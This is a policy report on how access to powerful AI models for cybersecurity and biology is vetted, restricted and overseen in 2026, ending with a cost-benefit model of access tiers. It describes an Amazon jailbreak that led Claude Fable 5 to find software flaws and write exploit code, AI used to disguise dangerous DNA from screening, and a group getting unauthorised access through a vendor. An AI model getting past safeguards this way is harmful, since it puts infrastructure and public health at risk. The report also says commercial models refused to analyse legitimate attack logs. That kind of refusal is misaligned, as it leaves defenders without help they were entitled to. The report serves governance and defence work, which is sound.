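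The head of a laboratory at an American university can apply through an academic plan even if the university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. The plan does not cover universities outside the United States, so a small laboratory in Nairobi would have to get access through an organisation with a business contract, which it may not be able to afford.

GPT-Rosalind depends heavily on this entry review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, except malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. It also chose to look for misuse afterwards rather than use automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI can then narrow or withdraw a customer's access, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read. Slower monitoring still makes more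 sense here than against a hacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, because someone making a biological weapon has a long period of laboratory work ahead.

The published results measure the model's ability, not the programme's effect on safety. In a test on real laboratory procedures, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 55.8%. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested the April version on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten attempts at predicting what the sequences do beat more than 95% of human experts. But in OpenAI's test of designing DNA that binds to particular proteins, the June version did much worse than a simple, free program. The gain over GPT-5.5 looks modest, so the main benefit may be fewer refusals, as with OpenAI's cyber models.

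Checks on qualifications cannot rule out misuse by working scientists, who are the people most likely to have the employer, degree and publications that a reviewer asks for. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked them. Such research may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder also notes that no law required Anthropic to act.

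### Rating specialised tools

Filters that read requests and answers don't work well for many specialised models, because these models often output sequences or structures rather than text. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, and that new threats are designed to evade detection. They would rely more on know-your-customer checks, like those required of banks.

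The most detailed plan for verified access in biology is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels. Developers first assess how much a tool could help with a list of harmful uses, such as designing a more harmful toxin or making a virus more stable. The list comes from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains the underlying worry that models built for medical research could help someone develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures.

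A tool's rating can then rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many kinds of organism.

The checks depend on the risk level and on how the developer shares the tool. A developer that offers the tool through an API can watch for unusual use, so it can check its users less strictly than one that hands over the whole model.

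| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from sequences across many forms of life, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a virus used in gene therapy that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
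| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of dangerous pathogens and new experiments on their variants | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

A user must have a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. If users must also give a reason, they show identification or take a video call, and point to something like a publication or conference talk. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or the institution's oversight of the work, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

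### Keeping researchers in poorer countries in

Checks like these favour people at old, rich and famous institutions. Carter and Butchello therefore let applicants replace most of the usual evidence with a reasonable explanation, and one of their interviewees wanted a human rather than an automated system to judge the answers.

Suppose a virologist at a two-year-old institute in Ghana wants to use a level 3 tool. To use it through an API, they need only show that they belong to the institute. If the developer has never heard of the institute, a website or other public information can help. To download the full model, they would also have to prove their identity and their place in the scientific community, but a missing publication record would not automatically rule them out. Managed access might be more useful to them than a free download, because with the API they would not have to buy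 powerful computers or install the software.

To cover the cost of those computers, Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly. They also propose shared platforms that would run many tools and check users consistently. A university group whose only programmer is a student about to graduate could hardly host a tool and check its users alone. But a platform run by the US government might deter scientists abroad, and some researchers fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

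The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to solve the same problem for its own AI system. CEPI wants clear, objective criteria set in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access. It discussed the system with the World Health Organization's African office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

Academic incentives also discourage managed release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that these committees reward published code and weights, and that most would not give comparable credit for a managed release. Many journals and funders also require open data and tools. A developer who follows NTI's advice may therefore pay more for hosting and get less credit for the work. Companies have an easier choice because limited access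 also protects their business. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, through a server, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users.

### Controlling the data first

A published model cannot be recalled, so some scientists want to control the data that would make it dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of biological data falls into level 0 and stays open. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Level 2 covers the traits of viruses that could cause epidemics in animals. Level 3 covers traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread or how ill they make people. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones.

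Controls would tighten with each level. A user might need a physical security key to reach some data and face limits on how much they can download. The most sensitive data would stay inside a trusted research environment, so scientists would have to run their programs there. These environments can handle ordinary analysis, but they usually have far less computing power than training a large model requires.

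There is good evidence so far that a biological model's abilities depend on its training data. When the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins, the model did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, did badly on human viruses after its developers left out related genomes. Someone with the right data can undo some of this effect, as with the filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Further training on human viruses improved Evo 2's performance on them, which is why the proposal also calls for controlling the data, as well as leaving it out of training.

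Yassif notes that removing data already on the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health work. Controls would instead apply to the much larger datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. If the controls worked, they could make open models safer to publish, because people who downloaded one would lack the data to make it dangerous.

The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs detailed experimental data to learn the most dangerous skills. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, controls on a narrow set of experiments will offer little protection, and broader ones would burden many more researchers. The proposal would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen behind a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers would need the data quickly. This is sensible,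 but nobody could withdraw the data after the outbreak.

### Screening DNA orders

An attacker would usually need DNA to turn a harmful design into something physical, and laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to specification. In DNA synthesis screening, these companies compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who is buying. For a harmless sequence, good practice is to confirm that the customer belongs to an institution. For a suspicious one, companies often want documents and signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, which is more than NTI asks for even at its highest risk level.

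The case for screening gene orders is that it works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. It also affects fewer honest people than restricting AI models does, since many students ask a model about dangerous viruses but few scientists order a virus's genes.

AI may make it harder to catch dangerous DNA orders by comparing them with known threats. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science tested whether biological AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. The researchers concluded that some of their data and tools could help people evade screening, so they released them in tiers instead of publishing everything. Screening companies have since improved their software, though it still misses some altered sequences. NTI has also developed a standard for attaching information about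 a design's intended function, which would help DNA companies judge unfamiliar sequences. Someone who runs an open model can remove that information, so a company should treat its absence as a reason to ask more questions.

Screening also offers little protection if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't do it. Gounder points to gaps in both DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research. Laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, in which case no outside company sees the order and screening happens only if the manufacturer has built it into the machine. Some biological attacks, such as those that use a poison extracted from a plant, need no synthetic DNA.

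Automation could weaken the physical barrier. Carter and Butchello warn that AI tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight, since they can carry out experiments as well as design them. The novices in the 2025 trial failed mostly at practical work, which a robot could do for them. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers will therefore need to check who those customers are and what they want made, as DNA companies do.

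## Who decides who gets in, and to whom do they answer?

AI companies decide most applications for access, but since June 2026 the US government has had a say in some of the most important ones. Applicants rejected by either have little recourse. The companies now publish some of their conditions, but the government has kept its rules for reviewing new models secret.

### The executive order on early review

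The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that, soon after Project Glasswing began, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access to a total of about 120 organisations, citing concerns about security and computing power. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations on 2 June.

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on reviewing the most capable models before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Its main provisions would let developers give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and choose those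 partners together with the government.

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a water company left off the list of trusted partners could not use the order to challenge its exclusion. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but those institutions cannot enforce that instruction.

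### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive under export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. He told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employed.

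The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak.

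Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials were already worried about Mythos. The news agency AP (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, as saying that Amodei had told Washington in April that he "had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".

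Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed nothing dangerous. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis.

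If Anthropic and Stamos were right, the marginal risk of leaving Fable available was close to zero, at least for this jailbreak. The government's best defence is that it could not be sure of this on 12 June. Behind its filters, Fable had the same abilities as Mythos, and a trick that unlocks a minor task sometimes leads to one that unlocks a serious task. That uncertainty could justify a short suspension while experts ran more tests. It does not explain why the directive singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

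### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. AP reports that the Trump administration had approved these customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the company had shared their participation with the government.

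OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing customers company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

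The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That wording is closer to a licence than to the voluntary review in the executive order. Axios also reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

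Quartz (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release. The Decoder adds that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran extra tests before the approval, and that there were no binding standards for releasing such models. The public had waited 13 days for OpenAI's model and had lost access to Anthropic's for 18 days. These delays were short, but foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos when Fable came back.

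### Who decides now

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the US government was taking over the selection of partners for new models through a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) reported that companies would need its agreement before bringing partners into a launch. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

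Anthropic's October rules give the government a narrower role, at least on paper. It helps review applicants only for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Those applicants must satisfy two bodies, one of which has not published its standards.

The administration finished the model-review framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classified the test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official responded that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered or who the trusted partners were.

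On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get the rules. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group had asked for them in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal authority. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. Protect Democracy also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before a case is decided.

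A week later, 28 organisations wrote to Trump with the same request. They included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework for national security, but argues that it must disclose the standards and how the process works.

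In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models' capabilities, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of it as "police yourselves". The terms Mascellino describes cover the safety of the models but not how a company should treat people who apply to use them.

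### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the makers of general-purpose models for information and documents, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to help. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, contrasts this published legal basis with the American order, which relies on a threshold that outsiders cannot see. RUSI objects to governments using secret criteria to examine models before release, but not to the examinations themselves.

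The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

These powers let the Commission hold back a model it considers unsafe. They are much less useful to a Portuguese hospital that cannot get a model it wants, because fining Anthropic or keeping its models off the European market would not get the hospital into a programme. The Commission also could not have reversed the American directive of 12 June.

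Outside testers have a related problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, according to RUSI, and companies are wary of opening their models to the Commission's AI Office because it also regulates them. The Commission could therefore struggle to learn what it needs, even with strong legal powers.

### Choosing winners

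The main objection to the present system is that companies and officials decide who will do well without having to justify their choices. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview while it was restricted. Lobbying favours applicants who already know someone at the company or can pay people to make their case. Two equally good security firms could end up with very different tools because only one had a contact at Anthropic.

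Since October, Anthropic's published conditions have made access to its lower tiers less dependent on connections. But the companies still have commercial reasons to prefer some customers. They may hesitate to admit a firm that competes with their own security products, and may welcome one that spends heavily on their models. Even if such preferences rarely affect decisions, an applicant has reason to want the decision checked.

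Fable's launch is an example of a company restricting a model partly in its own interest. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American foreign policy institute, describes how Fable's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Users got a notice when this happened because a request was about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not when the reason was suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. AI researchers complained that the hidden switches misled them and held back open research. Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible on 11 June.

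Distillation can be a security problem, since it may give others a dangerous capability without the safeguards. It also helps Anthropic's competitors. An outsider can't easily tell which of these concerns led to a particular restriction, and a user who doesn't know about the restriction can't ask why it exists.

Government involvement can also give some companies an advantage over others. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories warn that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models. A small developer would not know whether its next model was likely to be covered, or what the government would want from it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies left out of the briefings could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. RUSI adds that early cooperation with the government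 may help a company win public contracts, so a large developer might benefit from a process it would rather not have.

Officials can also use access decisions to reward or punish. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical objections to some military uses of AI, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic was suing over this when the June directive arrived. The Stimson Center argues that this history is a reason to ask whether any given restriction serves safety or political leverage. The Amazon report shows that the June directive had at least some basis in safety. But when a government gives no detailed reasons, it is hard to rule out a political motive.

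RUSI thinks the lack of a common standard makes this pressure worse, because each company has to negotiate with the government alone. A company already in dispute with the Pentagon is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. With shared rules, it could at least point out that the government was asking more of it than of its rivals.

### Access for other countries

The June directive showed foreign governments and companies that they could lose access to an American model overnight. A British bank could have met every condition Anthropic set and still been cut off on a Friday evening because of a dispute about a jailbreak in a different product. When Mythos was first restored two weeks later, only American organisations regained access.

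Foreign users can protect themselves by building their own models or by relying on open ones. RUSI gives examples of both. The European Commission has proposed measures to strengthen European AI and its infrastructure, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Chile's president launched Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

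RUSI doubts that many countries can become fully independent, and training a leading model costs far more than most could spend. Open models are a more realistic option. Nobody in Washington can switch off a copy of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro running on a computer in Nairobi, so American restrictions may push foreign defenders towards Chinese models. Both RUSI and the Stimson Center warn that the United States could lose influence this way.

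A foreign government might still prefer an American model with good safeguards to an open one that its own criminals can also use freely, but it needs some assurance that access will continue. An agreement could give allied countries notice of a restriction, the reasons for it and a chance to respond, except in emergencies. Without that assurance, a hospital abroad has to plan for losing access at any time, which makes it risky to build its defences around the model.

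### "Somebody has to decide"

Defenders of the companies can reply that somebody has to make these decisions, often quickly, and that developers know their models best. If Anthropic had waited in April 2026 for Congress to set up an agency, consult the public and write criteria, the delay would have used up most of Glasswing's head start. Even the Stimson Center, which opposes long-term restrictions, concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

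The argument from speed is good for the first few weeks but gets weaker with time, because a company that had to choose 50 partners in a hurry can publish its criteria and reconsider its choices afterwards. Speed also cannot justify keeping a rule secret after officials have finished writing it.

The leading developers' knowledge of their models only partly justifies letting them decide who gets access. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, acknowledge that these developers see more of what their models can do than anyone else. But the developers also benefit from rules that keep competitors out, so policymakers should not take their advice at face value. Asawa and Gonzalez compare AI with medicine, where companies understand the drugs they develop well, but regulators, advisory bodies and outside researchers help decide whether to approve them. They think existing outside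 evaluators of AI depend too much on access the companies control, and they want independent institutions with enough money, computing power and expertise to help make such decisions about AI.

Deciding who should get a model also takes knowledge that its developer may lack. Anthropic knows how well Mythos finds flaws, but it has no special knowledge of which Kenyan hospitals are most exposed to attack, or whether a small testing firm in Poland has a good reputation among its clients. A government may know more about criminal groups and hostile states, but it has little insight into foreign applicants' needs, and it has its own reasons to favour domestic applicants. This suggests that developers should judge what a model can do, and that people closer to the applicants should help judge who needs it.

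### What a fair procedure would require

Anthropic itself has asked for better rules. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same standard can be applied to Anthropic's own decisions about applicants. In practice, a fair procedure would need:

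- published criteria, so that applicants know what to show
- reasons for each refusal, so that they can correct a mistake
- a deadline, so that a slow review does not work as a refusal
- an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision
- an outside audit, to find patterns that no single applicant could see.

Suppose Anthropic refuses a two-person testing firm because a reviewer overlooked its recent credit for finding a flaw. The firm can tell from published criteria that the credit should have been enough, and from a short explanation what went wrong. A second reviewer can then correct the mistake within days. If reviewers make the same mistake with 40 firms, each firm may think it was unlucky, but an auditor who examines a sample of refusals would notice the pattern. The auditor might also find that reviewers reject firms from some countries far more often than equally qualified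 American ones.

The table compares the two largest cybersecurity programmes and the US government's review of models with these requirements.

| Requirement | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | US government review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed, with some discretion | General | Classified threshold, unpublished framework |
| Reasons | Unclear | Unclear | No specific details in the June letter |
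| Deadline | Targets of two days and two weeks; none for Specialized Access | Unclear | Early access lasts up to 30 days |
| Appeal | New application after seven days | Unclear for applicants | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Outside audit | No figures on acceptance | No figures on acceptance | Rules withheld from the public |

Anthropic does best, mainly because a small firm can read the conditions and tell whether it meets them. Its process is weakest after a refusal. Applying again helps a firm that forgot a document, but it helps much less if Anthropic suspects the firm might divert its access, since the firm may not know about the suspicion and has no obvious way to answer it. Specialized Access is weaker still because it has no target for a decision and the second reviewer's standards are unknown.

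OpenAI has described an appeal process for customers whom its planned Private Safety Processing system flags for misuse. This protects people who already have access, but applicants would still struggle to dispute a refusal from Daybreak, because its criteria are so general that almost any decision could fit them. GPT-6 Cyber requires an extra approval, which is similarly hard to dispute. Google offers its Fairwind Program to vetted defenders, but press accounts do not explain how it vets them.

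The biology programmes have similar gaps. OpenAI publishes conditions for GPT-Rosalind, such as a clear public benefit, but reviewers have much discretion over what counts as "clear". Anthropic's programme for life scientists began by invitation, so no one else could apply. CEPI, the vaccine funder, has set itself a higher standard by promising objective criteria in advance, but it has yet to show how they work in practice.

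Fair procedures have drawbacks. If a provider tells a front company exactly why it looked suspicious, the company will disguise itself better next time. The provider can reduce this problem by naming the condition an applicant failed without revealing how it detects fraud. It could also let an independent reviewer see the full file when the applicant can't. Appeals also take staff time, but most people a good screening system refuses are honest, so many appeals would let in defenders who should have had access from the start.

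Governments can keep some things secret for similar reasons. If the NSA published its exact test, a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to contest it would not create that risk. A government could also act first in an emergency and explain later. For example, a law could let officials suspend a model for ten days but require them to give a judge written reasons and evidence to extend the suspension. Under such a rule, the government would have had to defend the June directive about a week before it lifted the controls.

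Those reasons would be easier to judge if everyone measured jailbreaks the same way. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things. The proposal is sensible, but the companies are writing a scale for judging their own products, so a government would need its own experts to check the scores.

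The lack of outside audits may be the easiest gap to close. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later. Those auditors will examine how each company manages dangerous capabilities. The standards could also require them to check a sample of access decisions and publish how many applicants each company accepted, how long applicants waited, and how often a second review changed the result.

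## How should an access model be chosen for a given capability?

The best way to share a capability depends on how much good legitimate users would do with it, how much harm malicious users would do, and how many of each could get it elsewhere. Published frameworks sort capabilities by danger and users by trustworthiness, but nobody has good measurements of the benefits, the harms or the availability elsewhere. Until then, a developer should prefer access arrangements that it can reverse.

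### Promote, manage or deny

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2025, sets out a detailed procedure for cybersecurity. Its aim is "differential access", which means arranging access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The developer picks one of three approaches:

- Promote access suits low-risk capabilities. The developer may publish the model, and it also helps defenders adopt it, for example with discounts or training.
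- Manage access suits medium-risk capabilities. Vetted defenders get help that the developer blocks for everyone else.
- Deny by default suits the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a state. Only a few defenders get in.

These roughly match open, accountable and restricted access, but promote access requires more of the developer than open access does. A town water company, for example, gains nothing from a free model that none of its staff can run. Even under deny by default, IAPS wants the developer to help defenders in some way, because attackers may steal or build an equal model and catch defenders unprepared. The developer could, for instance, keep the model to itself and use it to run realistic test attacks for other organisations.

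The procedure has six steps:

1. Assess the model's hacking skills on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts.
2. Set a specific goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Assess the defenders who could serve that goal, and choose among them.
4. Choose one of the three approaches.
5. Plan the rollout, including early access, technical help and subsidies.
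6. Build the controls, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring.

The developer considers who needs the model before deciding how open to make it. If the goal is safer open-source software, the people who can achieve it are mostly maintainers and independent researchers. A scheme limited to 50 large companies would reach few of them, however secure it was.

IAPS sorts defenders by how much other people depend on them and by how well they can adopt the tools and keep them secure.

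| Group | Others depend on them | Able to use the tools safely | Examples | Suitable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | Heavily | Yes | Apple, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike | Early access with few safeguards |
| Low-maturity critical actors | Heavily | Not without help | Many power and water companies | Finished tools, often run by a specialist supplier |
| Force multipliers | Less | Yes | Independent researchers, universities | Monitored access, perhaps in a closed environment |

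The first two groups get priority. Force multipliers would probably be the first to lose access if a model suddenly became more dangerous, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

The low-maturity group often doesn't need the most dangerous capabilities. In three of the five sets of infrastructure attacks that IAPS reviewed, the attackers exploited no major software flaw. The intruders who shut down the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. A tool that finds such mistakes might help a pipeline company more than a model that writes exploits, and is much safer to share.

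The scale in the first step is a weak point. It measures how much expertise a task takes, which IAPS uses as a proxy for risk because good threat models are scarce. Two AI models with the same score could still need different treatment, for example if attackers can already download an equivalent of only one of them.

### Sorting systems instead of users

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts whole AI systems into three tiers. AI for Learning consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. AI for Exploration is for research and development, with checks on users that tighten as the models become more capable. Full-Scale Frontier AI is only for vetted organisations. Their use is recorded, their access can be revoked, and the weights stay private.

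A system gets a rating on each of four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a developer can't get a powerful model into the bottom tier by describing it as a tutor.

This rule is simple and hard to game, but it ignores the benefits of access and what people can already get. A new model that was no better at hacking than the strongest open model would presumably still go into the top tier, even though anyone can already download one that is just as good at hacking. The paper also includes a curve of how access should shrink as capability grows, labelled "illustrative, not measured". Its best proposal is to have national AI safety institutes or an international standards body assign the tiers, so that developers no longer judge their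 own models.

Brammer (2023) rates six risks at seven levels of access in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Brammer rates the risk of malicious use as low when a developer publishes only a paper about its model, and low to medium when people can send requests to the model. The rating is medium when they can also inspect parts of a hosted model, medium to high when they can download it, and high when everything is public.

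Some risks do not rise with access. Brammer rates the risk of reinforcing social biases as highest when many people use a hosted model they cannot inspect. The ratings draw on interviews, a survey and existing research, and on a working group's judgement where research was lacking.

Like Solaiman's gradient, Brammer's levels mostly describe how much of a model the developer shares. A hosted model that accepts requests falls at the same level whether it has 40 chosen users or 40 million customers. The ratings therefore help developers decide whether to publish weights, but not how to choose between general availability, accountable access and restricted access, the choice Anthropic and OpenAI faced through most of 2026.

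All three frameworks reject a simple choice between open and closed access. They agree that access should become more conditional as danger grows, and that developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights. None of them measures how much good or harm another thousand users would do. Brammer's ratings cover only risks and leave out whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for models that link a capability to its real-world effects and help governments set triggers for action. It says even modest improvements in predicting those effects should help, though nobody can predict them perfectly.

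### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows which quantities matter. Let V be the monthly benefit if every legitimate user has access to a capability, and H the monthly harm if every malicious user does. Suppose that open access admits everyone, accountable access admits 80% of legitimate users and 10% of malicious ones, and restricted access admits 5% of legitimate users and 0.5% of malicious ones. Suppose also that benefit is proportional to the number of legitimate users admitted, and harm to the number of malicious ones.

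| Approach | Net monthly benefit | Best when H/V is |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | V − H | Below about 0.22 |
| Accountable access | 0.8V − 0.1H | Between about 0.22 and 7.9 |
| Restricted access | 0.05V − 0.005H | Between about 7.9 and 10 |
| No release | 0 | Above 10 |

A developer that chooses accountable over open access gives up 0.2V of benefit and avoids 0.9H of harm. The benefit lost equals the harm avoided when H is about 0.22V. Going from accountable to restricted access gives up another 0.75V and avoids another 0.095H, so it is worth doing only when H is more than about 7.9V.

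If V is 100 and H is 50, open access is worth 50 a month, accountable access 75 and restricted access less than 5. Accountable access is the best choice over a wide range of values because it keeps most of the benefit while letting in few attackers. Restricted access is the best choice only in a narrow range, and only by a very small margin. For example, when H is eight times V, restricted access is worth 1% of V.

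In this example, restricted access still lets in a few malicious users because people can get access without permission. Just Security reports that at least one group did so with Mythos, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows where the boundaries move.

| Change | Open access is best below | Accountable access is best up to | Restricted access is best up to |
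|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 90% of malicious users could turn to an equal open model | 2.2 | 79 | 100 |
| 90% of malicious and 90% of legitimate users could | 0.22 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Accountable access admits 40% of malicious users | 0.33 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Accountable access shuts out 40% of legitimate users | 0.44 | 5.8 | 10 |
| The organisations chosen for restricted access produce 40% of the benefit | 0.22 | 4.2 | 80 |

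If 90% of malicious users could already use an equally capable open model, a release adds only a tenth of the harm, and every boundary rises tenfold. With H equal to V, open access would change from a poor choice to the best one. But if 90% of legitimate users could also use that model, the release adds only a tenth of the benefit too, and the boundaries return to their original values. A developer who says that malicious users already have an equally capable model should also ask how many legitimate users have it.

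Attackers and defenders may both find it hard to switch to an open model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many small attackers and small hospitals could not use it without renting computers or going through a hosting provider. But some defenders do switch. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran the open model GLM 5.2 on its own machines.

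Weaker screening mainly affects the choice between accountable and restricted access. If four times as many malicious users get in, accountable access stops being the best choice once H is about twice V, instead of about eight times V. Turning away more honest users has its largest effect when H is small relative to V, where it favors open access over accountable access.

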